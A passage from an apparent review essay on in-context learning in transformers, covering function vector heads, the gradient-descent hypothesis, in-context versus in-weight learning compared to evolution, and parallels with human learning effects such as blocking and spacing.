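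Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified function vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. For a task such as naming a country's capital, they ran many prompts with ten examples each and averaged every head's output. They then shuffled the answers within the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The heads with the largest effects are the function vector heads, and the sum of their averages is the function vector. In most models, adding this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

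The model already stores the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so a function vector for "name the capital" only has to make the model use that fact and does not have to contain any capitals itself. On familiar tasks like this one, function vectors look like a mechanism for recognition.

Yin and Steinhardt tested whether induction heads or function vector heads matter more in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. Disabling either kind reduced accuracy, but many heads score fairly high on both measures, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. So they repeated the experiment without disabling any head in the top 2 per cent of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling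 function vector heads still reduced it a great deal.

The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from what each group measured. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th, which shows how much it gains from a longer context. In all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more for this gain than function vector heads did. Induction heads mattered much less for solving a task from ten examples. In a family of models trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but the researchers never saw one turn into an induction head. They suspect that the simple mechanism helps training find the more complex one.

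Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for recognition and learning directly, using seven classification datasets with eight examples in each prompt. They found that some attention heads, which they called task recognition heads, push the activations towards the whole set of possible labels. Others, the task learning heads, push the activations from the wrong labels towards the right one. The researchers disabled the top 3 per cent of each kind in a model with 8 billion parameters. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. Without the learning heads, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30 per cent. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, as one would expect of a mechanism that makes every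 label more likely.

Even a so-called learning head might pick "positive" for a good review using only what the model already knew. To test this, the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1. Disabling the recognition heads now had little effect, while disabling the learning heads hurt performance as much as before. The model could not have known from training that 1 stood for good reviews in this prompt, so it must have learned that from the examples. But it could already tell good reviews from bad ones and only had to connect that distinction to a new symbol, which is a fairly shallow kind of learning.

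The two abilities may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both through pretraining and found that they competed, and that models in which they competed more strongly did worse at in-context learning.

### Do language models run gradient descent on their context?

A transformer's weights can be set so that it performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and training finds such weights in some very small networks. Dai and colleagues argued for the stronger claim that ordinary language models do something equivalent to fine-tuning themselves on the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from small regression networks offer little support for that claim.

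Dai and colleagues supported their claim by comparing how examples in the context changed the output of each attention layer with how fine-tuning on the same examples changed it. They measured how closely the directions of the two changes agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and found two problems.

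The first problem was a step that rescaled the outputs before comparing them. Deutch and colleagues showed that, after this step, even two unrelated random changes could score 0.25. The model's average was 0.187 with the rescaling and 0.102 without it. The second problem was the lack of a suitable baseline. Networks that had never been trained scored between 0.04 and 0.18 on five datasets, and the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so a similarity score that it also reaches is not evidence of learning. The formula from Dherin and colleagues has the same limitation because it also holds for random weights. On a second measure, based on where the heads directed their attention, the trained model scored 0.31 on one dataset and the untrained network scored 0.05, but on others their scores were close.

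Deutch and colleagues also found a difference in how information travels. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer with gradients that come back from later layers. When they used a version of gradient descent designed to obey the forward-pass restriction, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167. That is still low, but a weaker form of the claim may still hold.

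Shen and colleagues object that gradient descent on the average error of a set of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's answers change with the order of the examples. They showed that the answers change by giving a 7-billion-parameter model eight news items in ten different orders. The objection rules out the averaged method but is weaker against versions that take one example at a time, because those depend on order too. More generally, though, they found that fine-tuning and in-context learning changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and that the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples.

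Shen and colleagues' argument from the weights is weaker. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some matrices are zero, and real models have far fewer zeros. But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations. Rotating the coordinates would give a network that computes the same thing with hardly any zeros in those matrices. Shen and colleagues conclude only that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

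The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* points out that a question about the capital of Germany is not a regression problem, so a model would first have to turn it into one, and nobody has shown how. The post accepts the result for a single layer of linear attention but notes that the match was imperfect with standard attention. It also questions GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues used to describe deeper networks, because GD++ has an adjustable setting that makes it easier to fit to the data.

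Defenders have answered some of these objections. One reader of the post replied that GD++ is less arbitrary than it looks, because it is close to what one would expect from ordinary gradient descent on a linear regression. Another pointed out that simple probes can read a provisional prediction from each layer of a language model, and that these predictions improve with depth, as they would if the layers were taking successive steps. The post's author answered that later layers of almost any network would be easier to read. The evidence for successive steps would be stronger if the same probe worked at every layer; in practice, probes lose a little accuracy when researchers move them between layers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with standard attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, a form of gradient descent that uses similarities between inputs.

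### Outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, question the idea even for small networks trained on regression. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials, the simplest being straight lines y = a + bx, with a, b and x between −1 and 1. They then tested the networks on lines with larger a and b. Two points without noise determine a line, so least squares recovers every such line exactly. The table gives the network's average squared error. For comparison, always answering zero would give an error of 4σ²/9 when a and b lie between −σ and σ.

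| Largest a and b (σ) | Network's error | Error from always answering zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 | 16% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 11.1 | 39% |
| 10 | 27.06 | 44.4 | 61% |

The network is still fairly accurate at twice the training range, but at ten times the range it is not much better than a constant guess. A real regression algorithm would not behave like this. When every target is multiplied by five, the predictions of least squares and of the gradient descent construction with linear attention also grow fivefold, but the trained networks' predictions grew by much less.

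Naim and colleagues traced part of the failure to the last stage of the network, which rescales the activations and so limits the size of any answer. But networks trained without that stage failed in much the same way, with an error of about 36 at σ = 10. Attention also narrowed when the query lay as much as nine times outside the training range. The first layer then drew on fewer than two positions on average, however many examples the prompt contained. Longer training, wider training ranges and other forms of attention changed the size of the errors but did not remove the problem.

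This result is consistent with Garg and colleagues' finding that such networks do not simply recall rules from training. It suggests that training produces a procedure that imitates regression over the range covered in training. It is less clear whether language models have the same weakness. They write numbers digit by digit, so a ceiling on a single numerical output does not apply to them directly, and their training covers a far wider range of material. Still, good results on familiar kinds of input do not show that a model has a general method.

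### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tests this question on language models at a large scale. De Wynter starts from a standard definition in learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if its error stays low on new inputs, even when they come from a different distribution than the examples. In-context learning can count as learning by that definition, and the remaining question is how well it works.

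De Wynter gave four models, including GPT-4o, nine tasks built from artificial strings. One task was to decide whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros, and another was to decide whether the second half of a string was the first half reversed. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the items, so a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95 per cent.

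Averaged over the four models, the best accuracy was 94 per cent for finding a fixed pattern in a string, 80 per cent for counting zeros, and only 61 per cent for reversal, where guessing gives about 50 per cent. The models usually needed 50 to 100 examples to reach their best accuracy, many more than the handful in a typical prompt. Conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on several tasks, but they trained on 2,000 items, so the comparison is not quite fair.

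One result is strong evidence that models learn from context. When De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started very low but rose close to its normal level as the number of examples grew. The models must have learned the task from the examples, since the instructions no longer described it. This learning was less robust than the definition requires. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell most when the models wrote out their reasoning first. Scores also varied widely between similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but weak form of learning that picks up statistical regularities in the prompt, some of them irrelevant to the task.

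The study left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle, and a later experiment offers some support for this. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on new meanings defined only in the context. Models with public weights often represented these meanings in their activations but still failed to use them in simple tasks. The best commercial reasoning models of the time were also unreliable on the harder of the two tests. On *CL-bench* (2026), whose tasks require new knowledge from a supplied text, GPT-5.1 scored highest of the models tested, at 23.7 per cent. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these results are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how large it is now.

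Niu et al. (2025) reach a similar middle position in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, based on experiments with a family of openly available models. They find that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

The second claim in the lifetime analogy, that real language models use a learning procedure on their context, is therefore true in a limited sense. Recognition alone can't explain how models follow reversed labels or classify artificial strings under meaningless instructions. But much of what looks like quick learning in ordinary prompts is recognition, and in the clearest cases of learning, models attach new labels to distinctions they already know or pick up regularities that hold only for inputs similar to the examples. Nobody has shown that large models do this by gradient descent. The analogy doesn't require gradient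 descent, but it does require models to learn things further from what they already know.

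## When does training store an ability in the weights and when does it leave it to the context?

In biologists' standard account, evolution produces fixed traits when conditions stay the same for many generations, because a fixed trait then does well without the drawbacks of flexibility. It produces flexible traits when conditions vary and the organism has reliable cues to the current ones, like the chemicals that the water flea detects. If training resembles evolution, the variability of conditions and the reliability of cues should also determine whether a transformer answers from its weights or from its context.

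### Stable and changing environments

Ku and colleagues tested this prediction by separately varying how stable the environment was and how reliable the cues were. They trained four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps each on two tasks whose correct answers could change from one training step to the next.

In one task, the model had to continue a wave, y = A sin(x + φ). Each prompt gave ten points on the current wave and asked for the height at another x. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the ten heights. They controlled stability with a number α between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old wave carried over:

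new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × random draw

They applied this rule to both A and φ at every step. At α = 0, each wave is unrelated to the one before, and at α = 1 the wave never changes.

The other task used Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from different alphabets. Each of 1,623 characters had a label, 0 or 1. Each prompt showed two labelled images and a third to classify, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. The model could copy the label from the matching example or recall it from training. To make the cues less reliable, the researchers mislabelled some examples. To make the environment less stable, they flipped each character's true label with a certain probability after every step.

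They then tested the models on prompts that conflicted with training, such as ten points from an unrelated wave. E_ICL is the model's error if the prompt is right, and E_IWL is its error if the training environment is right. The preference score is

S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

Suppose the prompt implies a height of 0.8 and the training wave implies −0.2. A model that answers 0.7 has a squared error of 0.01 relative to the prompt's height and 0.81 relative to the training wave's, so it scores 0.99. A model that answers −0.1 scores 0.01. A high score means the model relies on its context.

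As the biological account predicts, scores were high when the environment changed quickly and the cues were reliable, and they fell steeply as stability approached its maximum. On the character task, stability made little difference below about α = 0.95, where 2.5 per cent of the labels flip at each step. This may be because memorising labels was not much use even at that rate. By a rough calculation, with 128 prompts per step, the model had to classify any given character only about once every 13 steps, and its label would have changed about a quarter of the time by then.

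The one exception came when the labels in the prompt were always right. The models then kept relying on the context even if the true labels never changed. Biologists would expect a fixed trait here, because maintaining plasticity uses an organism's resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the context may take almost no extra resources in a transformer, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard to be worthwhile when copying already works.

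The wave task is a less clean test of stability, because α also affects how much the waves vary. Mixing old values with new draws pulls A and φ towards the middle of their ranges, and in the long run their variance shrinks to (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the original, which is one ninth at α = 0.8. A model that had stored a single average wave would then do fairly well, even though hardly any of the current wave is left after ten steps. Some of the apparent effect of stability may therefore come from the lack of variety.

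### Which mode comes first

The models also changed strategy during training, and the direction depended on the task. With permanently fixed character labels, they used the context at first and gradually came to rely on their weights. With waves at α = 0.8, they started by relying on their weights and learned to use the context later.

Ku and colleagues propose that a network first acquires whichever strategy is easier to learn, even if the other one is better in the end. For characters, copying a label from a matching example takes a simple attention circuit, while memorising 1,623 labels takes a lot of training. For waves, storing one wave is easy, while fitting a new wave to ten points requires a regression algorithm. The researchers measured the difficulty of each strategy by training models in environments where only that strategy worked and adding up the loss over training. The total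 loss was lower for using the context with characters and for using the weights with waves.

They also tested the idea by making memorisation easier. In a nearly stable environment where 95 per cent of the example labels were right, a model trained on all 1,623 characters relied on the context from early on. A model trained on only 100 characters relied on its weights at first, as the hypothesis predicts, but later switched to the context. The switch is harder to explain, because each label changed only about once in 2,000 steps, so a good memory should have been more accurate than the prompt. The learning rate fell during training and may have become too low for the weights to keep up with the changes.

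### Data that favour each mode

Ordinary text has no stability setting, but it has statistical properties that may play a similar role. Stephanie Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied several of them, also with Omniglot characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and one to classify. Four changes to the training data increased in-context learning:

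- **Burstiness.** The character to classify appeared several times in the same prompt, as an unusual name does in a news story.
- **Many rare classes.** Going from 100 characters to 1,600 meant that the model saw each one less often.
- **Changing labels.** A character could have different labels in different prompts, much as a word can have several meanings.
- **Variation within a class.** The model saw many people's handwriting for each character.

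Burstiness supplies useful cues, and changing labels make the environment less stable, so these results fit the biological account well. The other two changes work by making memorisation harder.

In most of these experiments, models that were good at in-context learning were poor at recalling labels from training. Models had both abilities when the characters followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r^s. With s near 1, roughly the value for words in many languages, the model memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from the prompt. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, did not learn in context from the same data.

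Similar effects occur in fine-tuning. *Contrast Matters* (2026), a study of translation, reports that models soon stopped using the examples in their prompts when those examples were random. When the examples were all similar to the text to be translated, the models tended to copy from them. Architecture also matters, and according to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), adding layers during training or running the same layers repeatedly seems to favour learning from the context.

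### When in-context learning fades

Ku and colleagues compare the shift from context to weights to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed a trigger from the environment comes to develop without it. In work published in 1953, the biologist Conrad Waddington demonstrated this by exposing fruit fly pupae to heat, which made some develop wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred from those flies over many generations, until their descendants developed such wings without heat.

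In-context learning can similarly fade in a transformer if training lasts long enough. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used the set-up from the 2022 experiments, with data that a model could handle either by copying from the prompt or by memorising. Those experiments stopped after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million and saw in-context learning peak and then decline, while the training loss kept falling. Deeper networks did not avoid the decline. More classes and a moderately Zipfian distribution delayed it, and a penalty on large weights prevented it for as long as they trained. The exception reported by Ku and colleagues is therefore less certain, because 50,000 steps may have been too few for the models to stop relying on the context.

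Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain the decline with a simplified model that uses whichever source has the lower expected error for each input. Memory improves with the number of times N that training has shown that input. With C possible labels, the avoidable part of its loss is roughly

((C − 1)/2) × (log N)/N

With ten labels, this is about 0.21 after 100 sightings and 0.03 after 1,000. Predictions from the context do not improve in the same way, because irrelevant examples in the prompt always add a little error. With enough training, even rare items become familiar, and the model relies on memory instead of the context. Consistent with this, small transformers kept their in-context learning when the researchers made the inputs noisy enough to hinder memorisation.

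Another experiment used a real language model, Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned on eight facts about where people live, including that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. When the prompt instead placed Kaitlyn in the invented city of Kjheergg and asked where she lives, the original model always answered Kjheergg, but the fine-tuned one sometimes answered Kingston. This shows that stored facts can override the context, which is a much narrower effect than a general loss of in-context learning.

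The theory does not explain why in-context learning faded in the 2023 experiments, where copying could in principle have been as accurate as memory. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer network and found that a hybrid of copying and memory replaced it. Suppose training always gave character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25, and a prompt then swaps them. Early in training, the network follows the prompt and labels X as 25. Later it answers 24, but only because 24 appears somewhere in the prompt. When the label from training is missing, it does little better than chance. The network therefore still uses its context, but no longer to learn which label belongs to which character. In-context learning did not fade when the matching example was the same image as the one to classify,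 probably because the match was easier to find.

Networks trained on a fixed list of tasks may lose the ability to learn in context for another reason. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that training always pushes such a network towards memorising the list, but that the memorising solution, when only partly fitted, is close to the general one, so the network generalises before it memorises the list.

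### How learning can guide evolution

Offspring do not inherit what their parents learned, although genetic assimilation can look like the inheritance of acquired traits. In the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896, learning influences evolution by changing which genes are advantageous. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this in a simulation. Each organism had a network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them was useful. A gene could switch a connection on, switch it off, or leave it to learning, in which case the organism tried settings at random during its life.

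Without learning, evolution has to find one arrangement out of 2²⁰, or about a million, and a nearly correct arrangement is no better than a completely wrong one. If ten genes are right and the other ten leave their connections to learning, only 1,024 settings remain, and an organism that makes 1,000 random tries will succeed about 62 per cent of the time, or about 86 per cent if an eleventh gene is right. Each correct gene now brings an advantage, so selection can accumulate them one by one. In the simulation, evolution solved the problem only with learning.

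Hinton and Nowlan note that this benefit differs from coping with an unpredictable environment, because the target in their simulation never moves. They also found little selection pressure to fix the last few genes, since learning could fill in a few connections almost at once. The exception in the character task may have a similar cause, because the training error is small when copying already gives the right answer, so training changes the weights little.

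Ku and colleagues leave open whether early in-context learning helps a transformer store abilities in its weights later. The 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. Networks struggled to learn from data that required in-context learning, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had already settled on the hybrid strategy. In-context learning and the hybrid strategy share that layer, so progress towards the slower hybrid strategy can make the faster in-context learning possible.

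Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated evolution and learning together in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent and selected the ones that performed best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parent's weights from before this training, with small random changes. One task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at this task before training than networks that had not evolved, but they mastered it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

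The journal *eLife* published the paper and judged the work useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that went through repeated training and random changes without selection, since it is unclear how much selection contributed. The reviewer also noted that real evolution prepares animals for many tasks, while these networks evolved and learned on the same one. The other reviewer thought the method was largely a rediscovery of an existing form of meta-learning and that the results might depend heavily on the amount of training per generation. Even if the speed-up holds, the evolved networks learn by changing their weights, as brains change their synapses, so they are a closer model of a newborn animal than of a transformer that learns with its weights fixed.

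### How much the parallel supports the analogy

Ku and colleagues compare transformers and organisms by function and do not claim that they share a mechanism. The functional parallel holds up fairly well, but almost any process that reduces average error would store what stays the same and use current information for what varies. Human learning within a lifetime shows a similar pattern. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) found that people and transformers respond alike to the variety of their training examples. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether training corresponds to evolution or to a lifetime.

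The experiments also used small networks, and the context had to supply only a label or the shape of a wave. Learning so little from the context is close to plasticity, and is weak evidence about whether a context could teach something as complex as chess. Nobody had seen in-context learning fade in large language models. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because natural language has so many rare words, but they did not test such models.

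Stability helps explain why a language model already knows English when a session opens. English is much the same across millions of training documents, so it is worth storing in the weights. Human genes could not store a language this way, because languages differ from place to place and change within centuries, so each child has to learn one. Much of what a person must learn in a lifetime is stable across a language model's training documents. The model learns from the context what changes from one document to the next, such as who the characters are or what a new abbreviation means.

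## Does learning in context behave like human learning?

Psychologists have long studied how the order, variety and spacing of examples affect what people learn. Researchers can vary the same things in a transformer's context or training data. The third claim in the lifetime analogy is that in-context learning resembles human learning. If it does, the changes that help or hurt human learning should have roughly the same effects on models.

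### Blocked and interleaved examples

A teacher can present examples in blocks, finishing one kind before starting the next, or interleave them at random. Neither order is always better. In a 2016 experiment by Noh and colleagues, people learned better from blocks when the categories had a simple rule (d = 0.47) and better from interleaved examples when they did not (d = 0.33). The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means the average person in the better group scores higher than about 68 per cent of the other group, so both effects are modest.

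A common explanation is that people have two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules and one that slowly builds up associations. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, argue that a single network can produce both effects if it learns in context and in its weights. Their task used descriptions of 64 lines, one for each combination of eight lengths and eight orientations, divided into two categories. In the rule-like version, only one feature determined the category, so short lines might be "A" and long ones "B". In the rotated version, the boundary ran diagonally, so both features mattered and no short rule described it. The network saw 32 labelled lines, 16 from each category, either in blocks or interleaved.

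The researchers first tested each kind of learning separately. For in-weight learning, they trained a new network on the 32 lines and tested it on the same lines. For in-context learning, they meta-trained a network on 12,000 other category tasks, froze its weights, put the 32 lines in its context and asked about the other 32. An earlier version of the study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), gives the accuracies:

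| Condition | In weights (studied lines) | In context (new lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-like, blocked | 50% | 99% |
| Rule-like, interleaved | 100% | 89% |
| Rotated, blocked | 50% | 71% |
| Rotated, interleaved | 98% | 63% |

In-weight learning needed interleaving. When the examples were blocked, the network learned the first category, overwrote it while learning the second, and ended with half the lines wrong. In-context learning worked best when the task followed a rule and the examples were blocked. The researchers then let the meta-trained network change its weights too. On the rotated task, where its context had helped less, it got 62 per cent of the studied lines right after blocked training and 100 per cent after interleaved training. One network therefore showed both human effects. The comparison slightly favours this conclusion, because it tests one effect on new lines before any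 weight changes and the other on studied lines after them.

### Combining a colour with an animal

Russin and colleagues adapted a second task from a 2022 experiment by Dekker and colleagues, in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. An animal's colour set one coordinate and its type set the other. Participants saw nine of the 25 combinations, one full row and one full column, and had to work out the rest. Someone who has learned that blue means column 3 and alligators go in row 2 can place a blue alligator without having seen one. Among people who saw the row and column in separate blocks, 47 of 58 could do this, compared with 36 of 60 who saw them mixed together.

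Networks that learned only by changing their weights could memorise the nine examples but did badly on new combinations. A meta-trained network with frozen weights placed 100 per cent of new combinations correctly after blocked examples but 23 per cent after interleaved ones. On a rotated grid it got less than 1 per cent right in either order.

The researchers acknowledge that these networks had a blocking advantage because every task in meta-training was rule-like and blocked. A network meta-trained on rotated grids instead learned new rotated grids well, showed the blocking advantage on them, and did poorly on rule-like ones. When the researchers shuffled the examples during meta-training, the network could learn from both blocked and shuffled examples, and the blocking advantage disappeared. So in-context learning can follow the human pattern, but it does not necessarily do so.

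The better evidence comes from two language models, since nobody chose their training text with this task in mind. Russin and colleagues gave Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 the nine examples as text, with no further training. Llama 2 placed 94 per cent of new combinations correctly with blocked examples and 83 per cent with interleaved ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96 and 79 per cent, but with only 80 answers per condition, its difference was not statistically significant by itself. On rotated grids, Llama 2 fell to about 24 per cent and GPT-3.5 to about 1 per cent. Both models are several generations old, and the effect may not last as models improve, because a model that solves the task in either order would show no blocking advantage.

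### Flexibility and retention

When people learn which response goes with which picture, they learn very quickly if they have only a few pictures to keep in mind. With many pictures, they need more repetitions but remember the answers better later. Brain recordings show weaker error signals when there are only a few pictures.

Russin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a network on a task and hid each example in the context from its attention with a set probability. The more examples they hid, the worse the network generalised from its context and the more errors it made while learning, but the better it did on the studied items when they removed the context.

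This happens because, for the loss −log p, the gradient on the score that the network gives to the right answer has size 1 − p. If the context already raises p to 0.99, that gradient is 0.01. If the examples are hidden and p stays at 0.5, the gradient is fifty times as large, so the weights change more. This result is more robust than the blocking advantage because it depends on gradient descent, not on a particular choice of training tasks. But it requires the weights to keep changing while the network uses its context, and they stay fixed in an ordinary session with a language model.

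### Recombining learned parts

The coloured animals are a small example of compositional generalisation, which means understanding new combinations of familiar parts. A person who understands "cats drink water" and "dogs like to play" also understands "dogs drink water". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain why human thought is systematic in this way.

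Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied in 2023 with *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented small languages, each with its own hidden grammar, in which some words stood for coloured dots and others for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. A transformer received some sentences with their translations into dots and had to translate new sentences. After training on 100,000 grammars, it could do this for grammars it had not seen, and Lake and Baroni reported that it matched or exceeded people. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method to spatial puzzles.

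Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, dispute the claim. They found that 179 of the 200 test grammars used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, with different words and colours. When they ran the trained network again, it answered only 41 per cent of questions correctly on its worst grammar, where it often confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example of "twice" applied both words to one colour and gave six dots, so the network had to work out that "twice" means two from other examples showing that "thrice" means three.

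The 41 per cent is the lowest score among 200 grammars, so it shows that the network can fail badly but not how often. The overlap with the training grammars matters more, because most of the test called for filling familiar patterns with new words. *From Frege to chatGPT* describes two ways to interpret this limit. If people can recombine ideas in ways that none of their earlier experience prepared them for, the network is a poor model of them. But an outer learning process might also have produced human compositional ability, which could then work best on familiar kinds of problems too. Deciding between these views would require problems whose structure, and not just vocabulary, is new to both people and networks.

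Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, examined how a network combines parts that it has just learned. Their task was to compute

b^(aˣ) mod 59

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59, and a and b are hidden numbers that change from prompt to prompt. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the first step gives 2³ = 8 and the second gives 6⁸, which leaves a remainder of 4. In a typical prompt the network saw ten examples of powers of a, ten of powers of b, and then four of the combined problem. It had met every a and every b in training, but the test paired them in new ways.

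The network made far fewer mistakes on the first combined problem than a network that had never seen the parts and the whole in one prompt. Probes could read the intermediate quantities from its middle layers, which is consistent with computing one step and then the next. When a prompt gave the powers of one pair of numbers and then combined problems that used another pair, the network failed, and further examples of the combined problem did not help, so it must have been relying on the parts. But when training prompts contained only four examples of each part and 16 of the whole, the network partly learned the combined problem directly from its examples. Teachers often introduce parts before the whole, and this experiment shows that the same order can change how a transformer solves a problem. The experiment had no human participants, though, and the network had trained on prompts in that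 order.

### Variety and repetition in training

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave people and small transformers the same task. On each trial, participants saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with one of the pictures repeated in the middle. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that picture's place in the ring. Nobody told them the rule. They could discover it or memorise the digit for each picture, since both methods gave the right answer during training.

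Each group had 150 training trials, but the groups differed in how often pictures were repeated. In one group, every trial asked about a new picture. In the most repetitive group, 139 of the 150 trials asked about the same picture. The researchers then tested whether people could use the rule on new pictures and whether they could recall the digits for old pictures when the ring held no clue. Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy.

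| Training | New pictures (needs the rule) | Old pictures (needs memory) |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 86% | 7% |
| Most repetition | 17% | 97% |

Transformers showed the same pattern in a more extreme form, with scores close to either 100 per cent or chance. Both people and networks switched from learning the rule to memorising at a Zipfian exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues had found that transformers could do both near that value. In these experiments, though, the average combined some networks that learned the rule with others that memorised, and very few did both. When half of the trials asked about varied pictures and half came from a repetitive set, more learners did both, with 62 per cent of networks and 34 per cent of people learning the rule and the digits.

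The resemblance is close, and the researchers got the same results when they repeated the main human experiment with new participants. But the comparison is between human learning and the training of a transformer's weights. People learned the rule in 150 trials, while each network trained on 640,000 prompts (5,000 batches of 128). This difference in speed is not surprising, because the networks started from random weights and the people were adults with decades of experience. Still, the networks learned in training what people learned in about an hour of their lives, which fits Byrnes's rival mapping of within-lifetime learning to training.

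### Spaced practice

People usually remember more when they spread out their practice than when they do it all at once, as long as the gaps are not too long. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, looked for this spacing effect within a context. They used random Markov chains, systems that move between a few states with fixed probabilities, so that a model could not already know the answers. The context contained 500 steps of a target chain, either in one run or in five runs of 100 with other chains in between. After a further stretch of another chain, they tested how well the model predicted the target. A perfect prediction scored 1, and treating all states as equally likely scored 0.

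In tests, all four language models retained more after spaced practice, and gaps of 100 to 400 steps worked best. Small networks that learned the same sequences by changing their weights gained little or nothing from spacing.

There may be a simpler explanation than human-like memory. A spaced context repeatedly shows the target chain returning after an interruption, which is also what happens in the test, whereas a massed context never shows this. Labels identifying the current chain also helped most with spaced practice, which fits this explanation.

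Kang and colleagues also compared the models' forgetting with a standard formula for human memory. Leaving out a scale factor for time, the strength of a memory at time t is

ln Σᵢ (t − tᵢ)⁻ᵈ

where the tᵢ are the times of practice and d sets how fast each one fades. They fitted d and two other parameters to each model and measured the distance from published human values. The measure takes account of human variation, so parameters drawn from the human distribution would score 3 on average. The lowest score was 273, for Mamba, a model that compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. LLaMA3, a standard transformer, scored 500, and the networks that learned in their weights scored 445 to 482. By this measure none of them forgets at all like a person, and LLaMA3 is the least human of the seven. The ranking itself is doubtful. The four highest scores all come from fits in which one parameter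 is exactly 2.00, which suggests that the fitting procedure had hit a limit.

Spacing can help in-weight learning too. *When to Review* (2026) applied a schedule from flashcard software to language models still training on new text. Reviewing the examples that a model was retaining poorly recovered old knowledge that ordinary continued training lost, and at the larger of two model sizes it preserved general abilities better than reviewing at random. The method chooses what to review as well as when, so it doesn't test spacing alone, but the result makes the contrast drawn by Kang and colleagues less general.

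### Imitation or a shared mechanism?

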